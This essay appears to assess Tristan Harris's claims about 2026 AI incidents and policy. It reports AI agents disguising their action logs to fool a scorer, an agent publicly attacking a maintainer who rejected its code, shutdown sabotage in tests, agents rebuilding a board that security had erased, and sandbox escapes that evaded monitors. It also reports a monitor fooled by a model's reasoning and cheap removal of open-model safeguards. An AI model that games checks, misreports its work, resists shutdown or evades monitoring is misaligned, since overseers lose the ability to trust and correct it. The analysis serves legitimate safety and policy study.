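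AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models do better in such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes two explanations, that the models are better trained or that they are better at noticing a test. Improvement from training should carry over to real work, but improvement from noticing the test may not.

Most deception in the OpenAI incident was aimed at the automated scorer. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained actions that agents had successfully disguised. In the reasoning the investigators saw, the agents were always trying to fool the scorer, never people. The Record draws the same contrast between the British case and others that METR has documented. But people rely on the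 agents' records to find out what happened, so an agent that falsifies them to fool a scorer also deceives people, whether or not it means to.

All of these events began as tests. Anthropic (2026) cites a case from ordinary use, involving an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. After a volunteer maintainer of popular charting software rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This was closer to bullying than to deception.

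### Shutdown resistance

The best-known evidence for shutdown resistance, Harris's fourth behavior, is from 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs in which Palisade told it to allow the shutdown. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reported sabotage rates of up to 97% for some combinations of model and instructions.

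Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, replied that the models had received conflicting orders to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. On this reading, the models were trying too hard to finish a task, not trying to survive. Palisade's later paper supports part of the reply, since the rate of resistance depended heavily on how clearly the instructions were worded. But Palisade also found resistance under instructions that explicitly forbade interference, which ambiguity doesn't easily explain.

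These models are well out of date, and the incidents of 2026 are more realistic evidence. The models in those incidents were often persistent but showed little sign of wanting to keep running. In the OpenAI incident, agents deliberately crashed or ended their own runs because the results would help the group. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one told the others that its credentials no longer worked. One of Anthropic's incidents started with a model that had tried to stop and couldn't.

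Even so, the agents are not easy to stop. OpenAI's security team erased the message board in early July, and new agents had rebuilt it within days. The agents needed the board for their tasks, so they had a reason to undo the company's countermeasures even if they didn't value their own survival. Still, of Harris's four behaviors, shutdown resistance as he described it has the least support.

### Harris's figures

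*Listen* quotes Harris as saying that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to go through 50 petabytes of information from the Hugging Face incident, and that one person reading full-time would need 66 million years to get through it all.

The arithmetic is roughly right on generous assumptions. Fifty petabytes is 50 million gigabytes, as he said. At 6 bytes a word, that is about 8.3 million billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping 63 million years. Reading for 40 hours a week would take about 270 million years, so "full-time" has to mean 24 hours a day.

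It's much less likely that all 50 petabytes are text worth reading. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 agent transcripts, which covered well over 95% of the message board activity in the main week. Many were millions of words or word fragments long. If they averaged 10 million fragments of four characters each, the whole set would come to 52 gigabytes, about a millionth of Harris's figure. One person reading without a break could finish it in 66 years, rather than 66 million. OpenAI also reviewed earlier training runs and the later attack on its own systems, which would add a great deal. Even so, most of 50 petabytes would probably be machine logs, copies of files and other data that nobody would read in full.

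OpenAI's August account doesn't include the volume or the cost, so Harris is the only source for both. The cost is plausible, because the three outside investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis in six days, or $67,000 a day, on a small part of the material. A company examining everything could well spend several times as much.

### Using AI to watch AI

Harris's point doesn't depend on there being petabytes of records. Sixty-six years is also too long to spend reading the records, so people have to use AI to do it. He described the result as one untrustworthy AI trying to understand and control others.

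In the outside investigation, for example, Wijk and colleagues did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had joined in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. They still thought AI had let them understand the incident dramatically faster.

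When Anthropic tested a new monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated and nobody was at risk. The Record reports that in the British case, a smaller model assigned to summarize Mythos 5's reasoning at one point refused to continue, writing that it would not help with plans involving social engineering. The refusal was a useful clue to what Mythos 5 was doing, but it also left a gap in the summary of its reasoning.

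AISI examined the trend in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers now typically have one advanced AI review another's actions and written reasoning. Reading the reasoning helps only if the model needs to write down its plans and can't easily leave out the incriminating parts. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

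*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, details the findings. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only 6-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

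AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (45% of the remaining 36%). The refusals are a good sign about the model's willingness to escape, but the 45% better measures its ability. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

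Harris is therefore right that developers rely on AI they can't fully trust, and that the problem is getting harder. He went further than the evidence when he said there seems to be no good way of preventing bad outcomes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI had improved the monitors by studying this incident. The larger problem in July was that OpenAI hadn't turned on any monitors for these tests.

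### "Uncontrollability" or poor security

Harris called the Hugging Face incident "uncontrollability evidence" and used it to argue for de-escalation. Many security specialists would describe it as evidence of bad practice. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of containment, Anthropic connected its tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin said nobody was monitoring any of the three incidents.

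The companies' own accounts support much of this. OpenAI ran its agents without the protections it gives customers, and later found that its production setup can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. It had also missed the warnings in May. AISI admitted it hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that errors in its instructions made some runs look impossible to solve fairly. The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised that the institute had run such agents with no network restrictions. By October AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

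But weak security doesn't explain why the models misbehaved. Better security would have prevented the damage in all of these cases without improving the models' behavior. In some of AISI's runs, the model used deception even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. Anthropic eventually conceded both a failure of operational security and models that are not "perfectly aligned," TechSpot reported. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, adds that containment depends on detecting when something has gone wrong, and that detection hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

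"Uncontrollability" is still too strong a word. OpenAI's agents were out of control for at least 11 days in July, but the company stopped them once it understood what was happening. The incident shows that a leading lab failed to control its agents, but it doesn't show that control was impossible. But Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence and wrote that it might be the last one. More capable agents that were better at hiding their activity might not leave a company 11 days of evidence to find.

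### What this implies about the date of RSI

The agents in the OpenAI incident were trying to pass a test. Neither account of it describes them trying to train a successor or improve themselves, though listeners could easily take these behaviors as support for the 3-to-12-month forecast because Harris mentioned both in the same conversation.

The incident does give some reason to expect recursive self-improvement sooner, because the agents showed skills that an automated AI lab would need. For several days, hundreds of them chose lines of investigation, divided up the work, built tools and passed on their results, with no human directing them. Few people would have predicted in 2025 that these skills would appear by accident.

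The quality of the research suggests the opposite. The agents already had answers that would have passed, but they put extraordinary effort into defeating a check that didn't exist, based on one inference from a published paper. A research director who used a lab's computing power that way would soon lose the job. The same weakness in judgment appears in tests of research taste, and running more agents wasted more resources without correcting it.

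Misbehavior can also delay RSI directly. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release, moved staff to security and alignment, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A company that wanted AI to design its next model would also have to trust the AI's reports of its own experiments. When some agents falsify records to satisfy a scorer, a careful company will keep people checking the results, so the process won't be the closed loop that Kantrowitz asked about. A reckless company could close the loop anyway by October 2027 if its models were capable enough, but those models might then be training their successors to pass tests the way the ExploitGym agents tried to.

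## Whether to stop before AI development runs without humans

Harris wants governments to ban companies from running AI development without humans before any company is able to. He could want this even if the 3-to-12-month forecast were wrong by years. His case does depend on such development being dangerous enough to ban, and he argues this mainly on the grounds that nobody knows what it would produce.

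Harris's *Oppenheimer* comparison supports his case. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air. Before testing the bomb, they calculated that burning air would lose heat fast enough for the fire to go out. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, because nobody has good measurements of the quantities that determine whether the self-improvement loop accelerates, so by the physicists' standard the labs would have to wait.

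Harris also thinks AI's benefits can't make up for losing control of it. On The Great Simplification in March, he said that AI that cures cancer does nothing to stop rogue AI, while rogue AI could wipe out the benefit of the cure. Dario Amodei disagrees with the first of these claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. Waiting also has a downside. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

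Harris's comparison with Reykjavik is about timing. He told Kantrowitz that the Hugging Face break-in was AI's version of the close calls that led the superpowers to negotiate. In *Listen*, he said that now was the time to de-escalate, "not forever," but until people know how to go on safely. Reagan and Gorbachev left Reykjavik without an agreement, but they signed a treaty the next year. It covered missiles, which inspectors could count, and a red line for AI would also need something inspectors could count.

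### Why no lab wants to stop alone

Harris says the labs "want the government to hold them back." The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that they are free to stop on their own. Harris answered that none can afford to, because a lab that stops slightly behind a rival will lose customers and revenue to it.

An example shows how both men can be right. Two companies, A and B, share a market worth 100 points. They split it evenly if they behave alike, but if only one closes the loop, that company takes 80. Each company that closes the loop adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which each would count as a loss of 200 points. If A closes the loop alone, it can expect 80 − 0.1 × 200 = 60 points, and B can expect 20 − 0.1 × 200 = 0. If both close it, each can expect 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 10.

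| | B keeps people in the loop | B closes the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in the loop | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| A closes the loop | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

A gains 10 points by closing the loop whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both close it and get 10 points each, when they could have had 50 each if both had stopped. Sacks is right that either company may stop, but as Harris says, the one that stops does worse.

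In October, Harris told Democracy Now! that the race changes once people are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to a rival. In the example, a company that lets AI development run without humans gains 30 points of market share and accepts an extra 10% risk of disaster. If it counted the disaster as a loss of more than 300 points instead of 200, it would stop regardless of what its rival did, because the expected loss would exceed the gain.

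But fear works this way only if stopping makes the disaster less likely. Suppose the risk is 20% as soon as anyone closes the loop, and B has already done so. A would then give up 30 points by holding back and be no safer, however terrible the disaster. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes, at second hand, a similar argument from Anthropic, which wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

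Profit may not be the main motive. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, argues that the labs are racing because they are afraid of one another, and that each chief executive thinks his own company is the one that can be trusted with AI. A company that believes this would see a rival's win as a danger as well as a loss of customers. That belief would also help explain how Evan Hubinger can work at Anthropic while putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, a figure Herbst quotes.

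Sacks's retort still has some force, because companies can benefit from restraint. If customers, recruits or investors rewarded a company with more than 10 points for keeping people in the loop, it would keep them there without any law. Amodei tries to create such rewards by asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made the difference. When he announced a delay to Anthropic's next model on 30 November, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Investors might react differently to a halt with no end date.

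An enforceable rule would change the companies' incentives. Suppose the government fines a company 40 points for closing the loop and has a 50% chance of catching it, so the expected fine is 20 points. Closing the loop alone now brings 40 points, less than the 50 for holding back, and closing it after a rival has done so brings −10, less than 0. Each company does best by keeping people in the loop whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. If the chance of detection falls to 20%, the expected fine is only 8 points, less than the 10 a company gains by breaking the rule, and both companies again do best by closing the loop.

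A promise to hold back doesn't change the companies' incentives if there is no penalty for breaking it. The companies can't simply agree to penalties by contract, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need the government's support.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Acting alone, Anthropic has gone a little further than the example predicts. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the trained parameters that make up a model). It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety-related projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it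 will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, the delay could halve its lead.

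Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days and thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic didn't stop its research, so its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods and use them when the run begins.

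The AI Futures Project thinks the 14-day wait would do more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The forecasters expect that to delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. A Superhuman AI Researcher due in September 2027 would then arrive in November, just after Harris's 12-month window ends.

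The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's proposed slowdown is too small. He had compared the labs to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. "You need to stop the car!" he had written in September. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If six more generations of Claude follow once RSI takes off, as he supposes, waits of 14 days each would add up to 84 days.

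### Slow down, stop now or stop later

Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build AI safely. But he does want to slow development. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

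Amodei's own figures make a delay of a year or two difficult. He writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The delay would use up that lead unless China slowed down as well. Amodei wants to slow China down by restricting its access to chips, and he backs three bills for this purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz supports all three, based on what he knows of them (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

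Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years rather than one or two, longer than any American lead could last. The AI Futures Project therefore favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating a slowdown by both countries. If China refused and kept racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The group also doubts that racing ahead would protect the lead. If an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, Lifland and colleagues expect China to be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights.

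Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The billing for his discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast summarizes his objection as "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Kokotajlo thinks humanity will probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Much of this disagreement comes from their forecasts. If Erdil is right that an intelligence explosion is unlikely in the next few years, a pause in 2026 would most likely use up political goodwill years before anyone needed it. On Kokotajlo's forecast, waiting for the public to understand would probably mean slowing down too late.

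Erdil's objection is much weaker against a ban on AI development without humans than against a pause today. Such a ban would sacrifice almost nothing until a company could run development that way. If that takes until 2040, the law will have had almost no effect until then. Harris also calls for de-escalation now, which would require sacrifices immediately, so his position has less of this advantage.

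Other critics distrust the people asking for restraint. ZeroHedge mentions skeptics who suspect that "pacing the frontier" will become a way to control access to it. *dario, please!* (2026), a post on the blog POP RDI; RET;, accuses Amodei of wanting to regulate open-weight models and exempt the big labs from antitrust law. It also complains that Anthropic restricts other people's use of Claude for biology while hiring biologists and setting up its own laboratories.

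This is a serious objection to some of the proposals. Licenses and bans on open models mostly burden outsiders, and rules that a leading company helped to write could protect it from competitors. The objection applies much less to a ban on closing the loop, which would bind the few companies that are close to able to do it. It also applies much less to a waiting period, during which a lab could sell its new model but couldn't use it to get further ahead. A critic who fears concentrated power has a reason to support both, since a company whose AI rapidly improves itself would have more power than any license could give it.

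### What Washington has done and proposed

Employees of the leading labs have asked the federal government for help pacing AI development, but so far it has left the companies in charge. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits and protections against AI getting into systems it shouldn't. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

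Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed almost the opposite. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, which the summary compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty." The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

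*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but that employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all asked for more government oversight than Trump wants. So Harris is right that many people at the labs want the government to restrain them, though they disagree on how much. Amodei's five principles for a law include the waiting period and a government power to block dangerous models, but not a pause.

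The bill's permanent ban doesn't match Harris's red line well. It covers AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could disempower humanity. An AI that is superb at AI research but poor at most other things might run AI development without humans and still not clearly meet either test. The first test could also cover models that people already use, and *Reason* magazine argued in a November headline that the bill would criminalize today's AI.

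The same article reports that Casar has called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement itself, a priority for the next Congress. This proposal comes closest to what Harris asked for, but its effect would depend on how the law defined recursive self-improvement. Under the loose definition, every leading lab would already be breaking the law.

### What inspectors would measure

Amodei wants the law to draw a principled line somewhere between everyday use of AI in research and full recursive self-improvement. The proposals so far differ on what inspectors would measure.

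| Proposed line | What inspectors would measure | How a company might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI development without people (Harris) | Whether people make the important decisions | Employ people who approve everything |
| No superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | A model's abilities across many tasks | Build a specialist in AI research |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days (Amodei) | Which models a lab uses for research, and when | Improve models in steps too small to trigger the wait |
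| A cap on computing power for AI research (AI Futures Project) | How much computing goes to research | Find methods that need less computing |

Although Harris's line is the easiest to explain, compliance with it may be the hardest to check. Anthropic's staff already lack the time to read everything their agents produce. If a tired employee clicks "approve" on a training plan, a human is formally involved, so inspectors enforcing the line would have to find out whether anyone understood the plan well enough to reject it.

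The waiting period replaces that judgment with dates, which an inspector can find in a lab's records. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the waiting period's effect generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a lab and its regulator could argue over whether each new model qualifies. The cap on computing has the advantage that chips are physical objects, but inspectors would still need to know whether each chip was being used for experiments or to serve customers.

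All four lines depend on having somebody inside the company. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun to let such evaluators in. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR's work at Anthropic supports this point, since METR could not publish everything it saw or stop a training run.

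A government could give evaluators that backing. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models, but warns that, given the current science, people will dispute decisions about which models are too risky whatever the procedure. Enforcing a rule against the closed loop would require making those decisions within weeks, because a lab that broke the rule could have a new generation of models before a court heard the case.

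### Open-weight models

Kantrowitz suggested that the companies' own safeguards were good enough, since Anthropic had kept its full Mythos model from the public and released a version so restricted that typing "mitochondria" could end the conversation. Harris answered that other companies' models make such safeguards useless. He said that American models "got distilled" and that Chinese open-weight models are now "just as competitive." Distillation trains one model on another's answers, which can pass on much of the original model's ability.

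"Just as competitive" goes too far if it means equally capable. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is an upper limit, so the gap may sometimes be shorter, but it implies that the Americans are usually ahead. If the leading labs now move twice as fast as before, that gap covers as much progress as one to two years used to. Distillation doesn't explain full parity well, because nobody can copy a model's answers before getting access to it, and the labs withhold their strongest models for a while. The claim is more reasonable if Harris meant that the Chinese models compete for customers, since many buyers would accept an older level of ability at a lower price.

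Most of his argument holds even if the gap is a year. A safeguard on an American model would then keep a dangerous ability from the public for about a year, until an open model caught up.

Harris also said anyone can remove an open model's safeguards "for a hundred bucks." He is right that people can remove them. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again, with far less computing than the original training took. The developer can't monitor how people use their copies or take them back. The $100 figure is Harris's own, and the actual cost would depend on the model's size and how thoroughly someone wanted to remove the safeguards. Removing them doesn't give a model knowledge it never had, so developers can reduce the danger by leaving hazardous material out of the training data.

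Harris would make it illegal to release open models with dangerous biological abilities above some threshold. He argues that biology favors the attacker, because nobody can instantly produce a vaccine for whatever someone invents. The proposal is controversial, at least among people who see open models as the main protection against a few companies controlling AI, though Harris said he didn't think it was.

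It would still be easier to enforce than the ban on closing the loop, because publishing a model is public, while a closed loop could run unseen in a company's data center. The tests would have to happen before publication, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and they would have to include modified versions of the model. Sanders and Casar handle a similar problem by covering AI that people could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. The threshold matters most, because a low one would take useful tools away from ordinary biologists, and a high one might take effect only after a dangerous model had been published.

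### Whether China would agree

An American ban wouldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing models, so Harris's proposal depends on China's agreement. He bets that the Chinese Communist Party would agree, because it cares most about "control and stability."

Recent Chinese statements give him some support. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, the news site ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life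 cycle of AI systems.

The essay in *Qiushi*, a Party journal, is not a binding commitment. Neither statement, as reported, includes an offer to ban the closed loop or to stop Chinese companies from releasing open models, which the government has allowed so far despite its interest in control. But American opponents of a red line often assume that China would race ahead, and the *Qiushi* essay describes the danger in terms close to Harris's, which makes it harder to argue that China would never discuss the subject.

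Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about much else, both think the United States should stop antagonizing China if it expects to need a treaty. Amodei wants to negotiate while keeping controls on chip exports. Those controls might give China a reason to bargain, or they might persuade its leaders that the United States wants a slowdown only to stay ahead.

The United States and China have taken one practical step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September and Amodei welcomed. It would help after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, if the country responsible had noticed it. Neither government could use it to find out whether AI development at a lab in the other country runs without humans. To check that, each government would have to let the other's inspectors, or an international body, see how its companies use their chips, and Amodei warns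 that compliance by authoritarian governments would be hard to verify.
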